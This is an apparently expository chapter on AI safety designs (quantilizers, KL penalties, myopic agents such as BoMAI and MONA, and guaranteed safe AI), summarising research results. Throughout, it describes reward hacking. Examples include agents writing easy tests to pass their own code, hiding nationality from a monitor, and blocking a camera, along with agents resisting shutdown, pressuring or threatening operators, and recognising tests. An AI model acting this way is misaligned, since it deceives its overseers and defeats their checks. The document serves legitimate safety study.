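A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows why the middle of this range can be best. Before any optimisation, a model gives a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre answer 49% of the time, and an answer that exploits the reward 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a faulty reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. A maximiser always gives the third answer. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 keeps the best half of the distribution, which contains the exploit's 2% and 48 of the good answer's 49 percentage points. Other values of q give these results:

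| Fraction kept (q) | Chance of the exploit | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.02 or less | 100% | 0.40 |

A real designer doesn't know the true acceptabilities and can't look up the best q in a table. But Taylor's bound limits the damage for any choice of q. Write γ(a) for the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Keeping a fraction q of the distribution and rescaling it to 100% multiplies each surviving probability by 1/q, so Q(a) is never more than γ(a)/q. Now let c(a) be the harm an action does, which can be any number from 0 upwards. Adding up over all actions,

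expected cost = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a).

The sum on the right is the expected harm of the base distribution. The expected harm of a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that of its base distribution, and that of a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. Because the inequality holds for every non-negative c, designers don't have to specify what counts as harm. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best option under such a limit. *When to use quantilization* explains that if no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution, the highest score comes from making the top actions 1/q times as likely and giving the rest zero probability.

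The bound also applies to resisting shutdown. If one human-like plan in 100,000 disables the shutdown button, a 0.01-quantilizer picks such a plan at most one time in 1,000. A quantilizer may also avoid the satisficer's problem with successors, because people rarely respond to a task by building a maximiser. Taylor's method needs only a base distribution in which such actions are rare, whereas Hudson's needs a list of them.

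### From one plan in a million to a likely disaster

If one human-like plan in a million is catastrophic, then with q = 0.01 the chance of catastrophe per choice is at most 1 in 10,000. The system reaches this limit if all the catastrophic plans score in the top 1%. A maximiser would choose a catastrophic plan every time if that plan had the highest score.

But a useful system makes many choices. If it makes 10,000 independent choices, each with the maximum risk of 0.0001, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63%. A human making the same number of choices would run a risk of about 1%. Raising q to 0.1 would reduce the system's risk to about 10%. Matching the human's 1% would take q = 1, which means no optimisation.

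The calculation assumes that each catastrophe comes from a single bad choice. If a disaster takes several steps, the risk can far exceed the bound. For example, three steps might be harmless separately but disastrous together, and a human might take each one time in 100. The human would then complete the sequence once in a million attempts. A system that quantilizes each step separately, with q = 0.01, can make each step 100 times as likely, so if these are the highest-scoring steps, it takes all three every time.

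Quantilizing complete plans avoids this because it makes no sequence more than 100 times as likely, but it gives up most of the benefit. If a plan has 100 steps whose scores are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, choosing every step from its own top 1% gives an average total of about 267. Choosing a complete plan from the top 1% of plans gives about 27, because good and bad steps largely cancel out in any plan a human would produce.

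The base distribution can also be less safe than it looks. Suppose half of all ordinary plans have a hidden benefit of 100, half have a hidden harm of 100, and the proxy measures neither. People following these plans do no net harm on average. But if the harmful half happens to score better on the proxy, a 0.5-quantilizer picks only harmful plans and does 100 of harm each time. This doesn't violate Taylor's bound, which counts harms without subtracting benefits. By that count, the base distribution already had an expected harm of 50, and the bound allows a 0.5-quantilizer to double it.

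*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compares the performance guaranteed by quantilizing, copying human demonstrations, and maximising the proxy. It assumes that the demonstrations do acceptably well, on average, on whatever the proxy leaves out. If the omitted part of the value has an upper limit, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. If it has only a lower limit, either copying or maximising the proxy gives a better guarantee than quantilizing. If it has no limit in either direction, only copying gives any guarantee.

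Carey then tested quantilizers in three simulated environments with deliberately poor proxies. One proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, which a standard learning algorithm achieved by making it fall over. The quantilizers did better than the proxy-maximising agents in all three environments. However, a quantilizer did substantially better than plain imitation only in the hopping task. In the other two, a hill-climbing car and a pinball game, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. In theory, pinball should have suited them, because the value omitted from the proxy had an upper limit. Carey's quantilizers learned from a few hundred or a few thousand demonstrations and only approximated the ideal distribution, so the tests don't refute the bound, but they suggest that the gain over copying people may be small in practice.

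A quantilizer also rarely or never chooses plans that no human would consider. If a cancer treatment has zero probability in the base distribution, no value of q will produce it. If it has one chance in a billion, a 0.01-quantilizer raises that to at most one in 10 million. Lowering q to one in a million would help, but in the running example it would also allow the system to choose a catastrophic plan every time. A quantilizer is most useful when good plans are much more common than disastrous plans with equally high scores. *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end* includes the objection that nobody can ask for something unlikely while allowing only likely actions. This limit would also seem to rule out Yudkowsky's pivotal act.

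Taylor's bound doesn't weaken as the system gets better at ranking plans, because it depends only on how much the quantilizer changes the plans' probabilities. A list of safe messages for an oracle is less robust to such improvement. But users want a smaller q as they ask for harder things, even though they need a larger one as they rely on the system for more decisions.

### Why a very accurate proxy may not be enough

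A designer might hope to avoid these costs by testing the proxy thoroughly and then maximising it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines what such tests can rule out. In the paper's model, researchers check that an agent's values resemble human values, then release the agent to optimise the world with ever-increasing power. The paper calls a proxy catastrophic if optimising it drives true value to its lowest possible level in the limit, whatever the starting point and method of optimisation. A weaker definition requires only that true value end up at or below some chosen level.

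In the simplest version, the world has a finite number of states and the test limits how many of them the proxy may get wrong. If people regard no state as perfect, a single error is enough to allow a catastrophic proxy. In one example, two trains approach a junction with two switches. People value the four settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for a crash, 0. A proxy can match the first three values exactly and value the crash at 1. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, and one wrong value is still enough. If people regard some states as perfect, a catastrophic proxy has to get all of those and one other state wrong, so the test can allow more errors.

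The main theorem covers continuous worlds, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. The true value and the proxy both vary continuously from 0 to 1. A proxy passes the test if, on states sampled from a smooth distribution, it is wrong by more than α with probability below β. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy can pass however small α and β are. They construct one by copying the true values almost everywhere and adding a very thin spike at the worst state. Sampling will almost never hit the spike, but a strong enough optimiser will reach it.

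Knowing everything people care about doesn't solve the problem either. In a third version, people and the agent both want more of every attribute but may trade them off differently. An agent running a restaurant might value both meals served and customer satisfaction, yet sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. A proxy that leads to this outcome exists whenever the outcome lies on the frontier, where improving one attribute requires giving up some of another.

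These theorems prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues describe the spiked proxy as unnatural and expect that most natural proxies passing a strict test would be well aligned. The theorems also concern unlimited optimisation, which is a reason to consider designs such as quantilizers. These stop short of the extreme and might be easier to redirect once people notice a mistake.

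Their own test supports this suggestion. Suppose researchers run it on the distribution from which a quantilizer draws its plans. If the proxy is badly wrong on less than a fraction β of the plans, the probability that the quantilizer picks one of those plans is below β/q. With β at one in a million and q at 0.01, that is less than 1 in 10,000 per choice. The same test gives no guarantee for a maximiser, which may pick exactly the plans on which the proxy is wrong.

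In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study objectives that depend only on outcomes. They show that, under their conditions, making a fixed objective safe for a sufficiently capable agent takes an impractically large amount of information about what people want. They point out that an untrained robot acting at random just falls over, while a superintelligent robot maximising an arbitrary reward might rearrange the whole world. They also show that limiting capability by the right amount can avert catastrophe and still give valuable results. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues for a limit on general-purpose AI partly because training never makes a model satisfy its objective perfectly, which adds to the errors in the objective itself.

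### Penalties in the training of language models

Language-model developers already limit optimisation, usually without quantilizers. The common method closest to a quantilizer is *best-of-N*, in which a model writes N answers and the user gets the one with the highest reward. An answer can't be chosen unless it is among the N samples, so best-of-100 makes any answer at most 100 times as likely as it would be in a single sample. This gives the same bound on harm as a 0.01-quantilizer, as *Explained simply quantilizers* also notes. *BOND* (2024) describes how to train a model to produce such answers directly, using the rank of each answer's reward among answers from a reference model.

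Reinforcement learning from human feedback often uses a penalty instead. Training maximises

average reward − λ × KL(new model, base model),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new model's outputs, measured in units called nats. In 2024, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, described all cutting-edge language models as trained with a penalty of this kind.

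A limit on KL divergence constrains an average over actions, whereas a quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become than under the base distribution. A 0.01-quantilizer makes any action at most 100 times as likely, and its KL divergence from the base is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. If the base chooses a catastrophic plan one time in a million, a policy with the same KL divergence could choose that plan about 38% of the time and otherwise behave like the base. The quantilizer would choose it at most 0.01% of the time.

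*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a policy can get an enormous reward with a tiny KL divergence from the base policy if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not very rare. Suppose the chance of a reward above t under the base policy is 1 in t². A policy that gets a reward of over 10,000 one time in 1,000 raises its average reward by about 10, with a KL divergence of 0.01 nats. A policy that gets over a million one time in 100,000 raises its average by the same amount, with a KL divergence of less than 0.0002 nats. All of the gain can be error, with no improvement in true quality.

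Quantilizers have a version of this problem. Kwa and colleagues also consider drawing at random from outputs whose reward exceeds a rising threshold, which amounts to quantilizing with a shrinking q. If the errors have heavy enough tails, average quality eventually falls back to that of the base distribution, while the risk keeps growing.

Kwa and colleagues found more reassuring evidence in two open reward models, whose rewards looked mostly light-tailed. One of them was also hard to push to a high score. If 1% of answers had used the best adversarial text they found, the KL divergence would have risen by over 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03. A KL penalty can lead to good outcomes when a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. But Kwa and colleagues doubt that the errors are independent, and think future reward models may have heavier tails.

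### When the trusted policy is only an imitation

Cohen and colleagues raise a problem that remains even if the people being imitated would never do anything catastrophic. Designers can only measure KL divergence from a model that predicts those people, and a careful predictor doesn't rule out behaviour just because it is absent from the training data.

The theorem uses an ideal predictor that assigns weight to every computable explanation of the data, with more weight on shorter ones. One explanation is that the human will go on behaving normally, and another is that the human will behave normally until some new event happens, then do whatever maximises the reward. Both fit the past data equally well because the event has never happened. If the extra clause takes 20 bits to describe, the second explanation keeps at least about one-millionth of the weight of the first. An agent can therefore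 wait for the event and then switch to maximising, for a total penalty of at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats. After the switch, the predictor assigns high probability to further maximising, so continuing adds almost nothing to the penalty.

This bound doesn't depend on how safe the human is or how long the agent runs. More training data helps very little. It rules out events that have already happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows extraordinarily slowly. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

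To test whether real models behave similarly, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent based on the language model Mixtral to play a teacher, rewarding it when the student's replies sounded positive. With a total KL budget of 20 nats for a 256-token conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which earned half the maximum reward because empty replies counted as neutral. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns, after which staying silent added little. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's teaching in 89% of comparisons. A budget of 10 nats also led to many empty replies. That budget allows an agent to do with certainty something the base model does about once in 22,000 times, but Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one teacher in 22,000 would behave this way.

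The experiment does not verify the whole theorem. The proof requires behaviour that is simple because it maximises reward, whereas silence is simple for other reasons, and nobody's control was at stake. The experiment does show that a system can switch to behaviour people would rarely show with only a small KL divergence. It also gives developers a reason to monitor total KL over a conversation, since 20 nats spread over 256 tokens is less than 0.08 nats per token, which looks harmless.

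A quantilizer that draws from such an imitator has the same weakness in its base distribution, but it limits how much more likely the switch can become. If the imitator has a one-in-a-million chance of making the switch, a 0.01-quantilizer choosing among complete plans can multiply that chance by at most 100, to one in 10,000. Choosing step by step offers much less protection, because the chance can be multiplied by 100 at each step, and three such increases are enough to turn one in a million into a certainty.

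Cohen and colleagues propose fixing the imitator by making it *pessimistic*. It keeps a set of explanations that fit the data well and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three explanations give an action 5%, 2% and 0%, it gets 0%. The probabilities may then add up to less than 100%, and the system asks a human for help with the remaining probability. As long as the true explanation is in the set, no action gets a higher probability than the human would give it. A KL penalty measured from this imitator is then at least as strict as one measured from the human. In theory, the system asks for help less and less over time.

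Nobody has a practical way to compute this imitator, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to substitute a collection of ordinary models where mistakes could be catastrophic. Designers would not have to describe human values, but they would need demonstrators who never attempt the disasters in question. The system would have to stop and ask when it was unsure, and Cohen and colleagues expect "decently-superhuman performance" rather than the best possible.

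Developers may not accept that loss. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind does not expect the benefits of satisficers and quantilizers to justify the loss, because they restrict planning on every task, even those where the proxy is fine. It is more hopeful about agents that plan only over a short horizon. These agents would have no incentive for elaborate schemes but could still optimise each step freely.

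## Agents that plan only over a short horizon

Researchers call an agent *myopic* if it gives no weight to anything after a point in the near future, such as the end of the current step or *episode*. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, an episode is a run of steps over which the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Unlike a quantilizer, which searches less hard for the best plan, a myopic agent can search without limit, but most ways of gaining power pay off too late to be worth anything to it.

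Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step for ordinary work. It can instead spend its first 5 steps acquiring extra computers, which earns nothing, and then return to ordinary work. From step 20 onwards, the computers double its reward to 2 per step. In a 10-step episode, ordinary work earns 10 and acquiring the computers earns only 5. In a 30-step episode, ordinary work earns 30, while acquiring the computers earns nothing for the first 5 steps, 14 over the next 14 and 22 over the last 11, for a total of 36. Acquiring the computers earns more than ordinary work in any episode longer than 24 steps. If the computers raised the reward by only a fifth, acquiring them would earn less even in a 30-step episode.

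Money, computers, influence and other forms of power usually take effort to get and are useful later. The same is true of avoiding shutdown. The agent in the shutdown example disabled its button because it would otherwise have lost the value of its task. If the operators switch a myopic agent off only between episodes, it loses nothing it values, so even a tiny loss of reward from touching the button will deter it. If they interrupt an episode, it still loses whatever reward was left.

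The cut-off has to be strict, so that rewards beyond the horizon count for nothing. Designers often make later rewards count for less instead, but a large enough reward can outweigh any such discount. If each step counts half as much as the one before, a reward of a little over a million at step 20 is enough to make an agent give up a reward of 1 at each of the first five steps.

Even a strict cut-off doesn't help if the agent can gain power quickly. If it could get the computers in one step and use them from the next, it would earn 18 in a 10-step episode instead of 10. The horizon therefore has to be shorter than the quickest dangerous plan, and nobody knows how long that plan would take a very capable system.

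### The agent in the sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent that cannot benefit from power in the outside world before its episode ends, however fast it works. Its computer is in a sealed room with a human operator and has no connection to the outside. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Pressing the button to open the room's only door ends the episode before the door moves, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step. Otherwise, the episode ends at a time limit. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, which locks the door again.

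Suppose an episode has 10 steps and the agent expects a reward of 0.8 at each. After the fourth step, it could persuade the operator to go out and seize a data centre for it. The episode would then end with a total reward of 3.2 instead of 8, and nothing the operator did outside could raise that total.

BoMAI's operator can read an argument or a research proposal and reward it immediately, whereas nobody could read the counterfactual oracle's scored answers. Cohen and colleagues include the operator to widen the range of tasks and don't count him as a safety measure.

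The door rule gives BoMAI a reason to keep the operator in the room, because it loses reward if he leaves early. It might try flattery, argument or threats. BoMAI is therefore indifferent to shutdown after the episode but not during it, which makes the time limit more important than it may seem.

### What the theorem proves

BoMAI starts with a huge collection of candidate models of the world, each with a prior probability, and updates the probabilities after every observation and reward. At the start of each episode, it takes the most probable model and plans the actions that should produce the most reward by the end of that episode. It sometimes lets a human mentor, who is not the operator, choose the actions for a whole episode, and is more likely to do so the more it expects to learn. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, there is only a finite amount to learn, so the probability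 of asking the mentor falls towards zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the long run the agent collects at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. They expect it to do far better, but this is speculation.

The sealed room makes outside power useless to the agent, but the agent acts on its model's predictions, which may be wrong. In one possible model, the reward is the number the operator types. In another, it is the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could alter after the episode. As long as nobody has ever altered it, both models predict every reward correctly, so the agent cannot tell from experience which is right. An agent planning with the second model might try to trick the operator into leaving the room and starting a process that changes the stored number.

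Cohen and colleagues therefore use a prior meant to make models of the second kind less probable. Each model has ℓ cells of memory for its calculations during an episode, and unlimited memory between episodes. Its prior probability is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. A model in which the agent's rewards depend on what its actions cause outside must track the outside as well as the room, so it should need more cells. Suppose it needs 1,010 cells and a competing model needs 1,000. Other things being equal, it starts out 1,024 times less probable if β is 0.5, and 10 billion times less probable if β is 0.1. The ratio between their probabilities stays the same as long as both models predict the data equally well.

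A world model is *benign*, in the paper's terms, if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on the effects that the agent's actions in that episode have outside the room. An agent is *unambitious* if it plans with a benign model. The theorem is that as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually plans only with benign models approaches 1. So for any chance of failure that the designers will tolerate, some penalty is strong enough. The theorem doesn't specify which penalty, or how many episodes will pass before the agent becomes unambitious.

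The proof needs three main assumptions:

1. The agent's collections of candidates include the true world and the mentor's true way of choosing actions.
2. Any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate one.
3. The room lets no information out while the door is closed, and nobody tampers with the computer.

The first assumption makes BoMAI impossible to build, because the agent would have to simulate the whole world alongside countless alternatives. Cohen and colleagues call BoMAI "wildly intractable" and offer it as a guide for practical designs. Safety depends mostly on the second assumption, which is plausible but unproven. They support it with a finding that, among the better programs on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, memory use rose with the size of the environment. This shows that larger systems tend to take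 more memory to model, but the proof needs a much more specific claim.

For the early episodes, before the guarantee applies, there is only an informal argument. The agent should learn very quickly that opening the door ends its rewards, and the mentor can teach it this repeatedly. Because the agent never sees the outside world directly, it should learn about the door long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans outside.

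An unambitious agent can still give bad advice. If the operator can't tell a correct solution from a convincing one, both earn the same reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that people can learn from such failures. After discovering that a solution was faulty, a better-informed team can go back in, look at a new proposal and ask the agent for the best argument against it. This works only if the first faulty solution did limited harm when tried outside, and the harm from Yudkowsky's DNA sequence that nobody can check might not be limited. Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously. The agent could threaten damage outside unless it gets a high reward, and would have no reason to call the damage off. But it could carry out the threat only through the operator, who can defeat it by doing nothing when he leaves.

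### Training each step on approval

At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a method that works with existing language models and needs no sealed room. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for its own reward plus the rewards that follow it. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion:

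value of an action = its immediate reward + the overseer's judgement of its future usefulness.

The agent can still make long-term investments if the overseer understands them. In the 30-step example, the computers yield 11 extra from step 20 onwards, or 2.2 for each of the 5 steps spent acquiring them. If the overseer adds 2.2 in approval at each of those steps, investing beats ordinary work, which yields 1. If the overseer sees no need for the computers, or doesn't want the agent to have them, it gives 0 approval and the agent carries on working.

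MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent takes at least two steps that together earn a high reward in a way the designers would not want. Farquhar and colleagues prove that when a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to influence its current state, reward and approval, but not later ones. An ordinarily trained agent has an incentive to influence both current and later ones.

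The researchers compared ordinary training with MONA in three environments, using the same step-by-step feedback for both. The first two environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash and had only two steps. In the programming environment, the model wrote tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. The overseer, another language model, judged whether the tests were correct but not whether they were thorough. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were too easy, then code that passed them without solving the problem. Ordinary training got a higher measured reward than MONA but did worse on good held-out tests. The pattern held on average over ten training runs. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at the problems for training to improve it. They believe this instruction affected what it learned.

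In the second environment, the model summarised an invented loan application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The correct answers matched the applicant's nationality every time and the applicant's finances 70% of the time. With +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA scored about 0.4, while ordinary training scored higher because the model had learned to pass nationality on in a disguised form. A monitor penalised summaries that revealed nationality, but its penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1 for both methods. When the researchers switched only the nationality on each application, the ordinary model's score fell sharply and MONA's did not. In one experiment they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality and got much the same results, so the monitor probably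 had little effect.

The third environment was a small grid where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected this, but an agent that blocked the camera could collect a second reward. MONA agents pushed in one box, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. MONA also corrected an agent that already blocked the camera when training began, in about as many steps as it took to train one from scratch.

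*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced this last contrast using DeepMind's public code and added several ways of learning the approval signal instead of writing it by hand. The language-model results are harder to check because DeepMind has not published the details of its training procedure. A fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions, gave no clear result. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude, but the agents sometimes tried it and always went back to competing, so there was no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent.

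### The burden on the overseer

MONA needs an overseer who can judge whether each step is a good idea, but it does not need one who can recognise a dangerous strategy, or a complete statement of human values. The agent will exploit errors in the overseer's judgement. MONA does not prevent single-step hacks, such as a flattering answer that wins immediate approval. In the programming environment, the agent could also have cheated entirely within its second step.

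Farquhar and colleagues argue that single steps are easier to oversee, and advise developers to make each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate. A more capable system can do more in one step, so its steps have to be smaller. They admit that this may severely constrain strongly superhuman systems, though they don't know how severely. If a system is capable enough, the largest safe step may be too small to be useful.

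The agent's performance also depends on the overseer's foresight. If the approval equals the true long-term value of every action, MONA finds the best policy. If it equals the value of each action if a human expert took over afterwards, MONA does at least as well as the expert. A realistic overseer's approval is less accurate. In the grid environment, agents coped with quite noisy approval when the researchers chose the horizon well, but very noisy approval led to more hacking than no approval.

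Trying to improve the overseer's judgement by looking at what happens after an action defeats the method. In the loan environment, the researchers based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model reached from each summary. The agent soon learned to write summaries that nudged the copy towards the answer that nationality predicted. Forecasts of what will happen can cause the same problem. Traders in a prediction market might notice the disguised information and correctly predict a high reward, which would lead the overseer to approve the summary without knowing why. The safest overseer approves an action only if it would help him finish the task himself, but then the agent can't learn plans that he couldn't carry out.

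Other research on judging individual steps gives mixed evidence. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) found that language models can often tell which actions helped to achieve a goal, even on tasks they rarely complete themselves. This supports MONA's assumption that judging is easier than doing. But the models judged well when they saw the whole sequence of actions, including what came after the action being judged, which MONA's overseer must not use. The tasks were also short, with at most 30 actions.

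### Short-horizon training and long-horizon goals

BoMAI's horizon is part of its definition, because its planner adds up only one episode's rewards. MONA changes only what training reinforces, and Farquhar and colleagues say this guarantees nothing about how the trained model will behave. For example, a language model trained to predict one word at a time still writes coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues also cite a 2020 objection by Richard Ngo that a model may learn to pursue aims of its own within a task. A model that has acquired a lasting character or goal, perhaps from earlier training, may pursue hacks that its rewards never encouraged. This is goal misgeneralisation, and Hudson's corrigibility transformation is also vulnerable to it, because the transformation too relies on an agent that ignores later rewards.

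Even if training works perfectly, an agent can stumble on a hack by accident. A step may win approval for a good reason and also happen to prepare a hack that the agent can finish within its horizon. Farquhar and colleagues think stumbling on a hack is much less dangerous than searching for one, which seems right, but they couldn't use this to prove that MONA rules out any class of hacks. A longer horizon also doesn't always make an agent more effective. In one toy problem they constructed, an agent looking one step ahead scores 91 in total and an agent looking two steps ahead scores −91.

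Developers could test for longer horizons by offering a trained model chances to give up reward now for an advantage after the episode ends. Consistent refusals would be encouraging, though a model with long-term goals might also refuse if it recognised the test.

### The cost on long tasks

Agents trained with MONA almost always earn less measured reward than agents trained in the ordinary way. This can be an advantage when the measure is faulty, as in the programming environment, but some of the loss is in real performance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. MONA keeps an agent from learning both good and bad strategies that people don't understand.

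Nobody has measured this loss on the long tasks that developers now want agents to do. The two language-model environments had two steps each, and the grid episodes had at most 50 simple moves. A compromise lets the agent optimise over a few steps before the overseer's judgement takes over. In the grid, this improved performance but made hacking more common. The agent could safely look further ahead when the hack needed more steps, but to set a safe limit, a designer would have to know in advance how many steps the shortest hack takes.

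Long tasks also take a long time to oversee. If a task has 1,000 steps and a person takes a minute to judge each one, judging a single run would take almost 17 hours, and training may need thousands of runs. The overseer would usually have to be another AI system, and developers would have to trust its judgement.

Developers already have some reason to reward individual steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, explains that a single reward at the end gives an agent less information about each step as tasks get longer. Most of the methods it covers try to produce step-by-step feedback without human labels. Such feedback alone doesn't provide MONA's protection. The agents that hacked in DeepMind's experiments had it too, and they hacked because training also gave early steps credit for later rewards. To get MONA's protection, a developer would have to remove that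 credit and accept some loss of performance.

Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend accepting this loss for current systems, because they think monitoring and fixing problems as they appear is enough. They say MONA may become necessary, though not sufficient, once systems can hide their hacking or stop people from correcting it. A developer in a race would then have to accept the largest loss when agents were most capable. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect pressure in the opposite direction, toward giving agents more autonomy and fewer corrections along the way, because human feedback is slow and expensive.

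That report, which Google DeepMind first published in June 2026, accepts that myopic systems could in principle avoid seeking resources and self-preservation "at least to some degree", but it lists new theoretical frameworks for myopic and non-agentic systems as research still to be done. Marcus Hutter, who helped prove the theorem about BoMAI, is a co-author. The theorem covers an agent that nobody can run, and there is no comparable result for the models that developers can train with MONA.

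## Proving that a system stays within stated limits

Developers could also require a proof about what a model will do, without changing its training or goals. The model proposes a plan or control program, which people use only if a separate checker accepts the proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave this family of proposals its name. David Dalrymple became the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

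### A model, a specification and a verifier

A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI itself:

1. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world.
2. A *safety specification* is a precise statement of which effects are acceptable.
3. A *verifier* is a program that proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

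The proof is a *certificate* that anyone can check. Suppose an AI has written a program to control the pumps of a water tank. The tank is 40 cm deep and starts half full, and the specification is that it must not overflow. In the world model, the water rises 1 cm each hour with probability 1/3 and falls 1 cm with probability 2/3, and the run ends if the tank is empty. The certificate can be a list with a danger value for every water level. The value is 1 at the rim and halves with each centimetre below it, which makes it 1/1,024 at 10 cm below the rim and about one in a million at the start.

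The checker only has to confirm that the value never rises on average. From 10 cm below the rim, the average an hour later is

1/3 × 1/512 + 2/3 × 1/2,048 = 1/1,024,

which is the same as before, and the sum comes out equally well at every other level. An overflow has a value of 1 and no value is negative, so if overflows were more likely than one in a million, the average value would have to rise above its starting point. It never does, so the chance of an overflow is at most about one in a million.

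Finding a certificate may take an enormous search, but checking this one takes a single sum per level, so it doesn't matter who found it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code, so people could let an untrusted AI search for certificates and trust only the checker. For systems with too many states to list, a neural network can supply the danger values, but the verifier then has to prove that they meet the required conditions in every state.

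Ordinary testing doesn't qualify as a guarantee because testers can miss problems. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The definition of guaranteed safe AI does allow some evidence weaker than a proof, such as an estimated limit on the probability of harm that becomes accurate with enough computation. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the definition, hopes to get estimates of harm from a predictor without goals.

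### When the world model is wrong

The certificate describes the tank in the model. Suppose a storm swaps the two probabilities, so that the water rises two-thirds of the time. The same tank will then almost certainly overflow. If the chance of such a storm is 1% and the model is otherwise right, the overall chance of an overflow is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01, or about 1%.

Proving a risk of one in a billion instead of one in a million would still leave the overall risk at about 1%, whereas halving the chance of a modelling error would roughly halve the overall risk. The 1% figure assumes that every modelling error leads to an overflow. If only one in ten did, the risk would be about 0.1%.

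Model errors also accumulate over time. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if a plan provably meets its specification for n steps, and the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the plan meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 1 in 10,000 per day, this lower bound is 99.7% over 30 days but 69% over ten years.

Their main remedy is to put the uncertainty into the model. The designers could allow the chance of rising water to be anything between 0.2 and 0.7, rather than fixing it at 1/3, and require a certificate that holds for every value in that range. The storm would then fall within the range, so the verifier would find no certificate and nobody would use the program. The true value could still lie outside the range, and someone has to judge how likely that is, because no proof can establish it. The second remedy is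 to monitor the system while it runs and hand control to a simpler backup if events contradict the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that, because of Goodhart's law, specifications may need to be highly accurate when the AI plans well. The same seems true of world models, because a powerful planner may submit exactly the plans that the model is wrong about.

### Describing catastrophe instead of value

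Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023) sets out how he hoped to use this machinery. For each unsolved problem he substitutes something he thinks people can state or prove:

| Unsolved problem | Substitute |
|---|---|
| Stating what people value | Describing what would count as a catastrophe, plus a few limited tasks |
| Building an agent that accepts a shutdown button | Ending each run with a timer |
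| Learned goals that fail in new situations | A proof that covers every situation in the model |
| The usefulness of power for almost any goal | A capped score and a penalty for disturbing the world |
| Plans too complicated for people to check | People check the specification, and a program checks the plan |

Supplying clean water is an example of a limited task. The AI could be superintelligent, but it would stay inside a sealed computing system with formally verified software, and only plans with a valid certificate would come out. Dalrymple says this would give people more time to work on value specification, which he considers a harder problem than preventing extinction.

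The score is capped because even a limited task can reward seeking power. Suppose an ordinary plan has a 98.5% chance of supplying the water, and a plan that also takes over the electricity grid has a 99.9% chance. A system that maximises this probability takes over the grid. If the score stops rising at 98%, Dalrymple's example of a reasonable cap, both plans get the same score. The system also loses points for changing the world from how it would have gone without any powerful AI, so it chooses the ordinary plan, which changes less.

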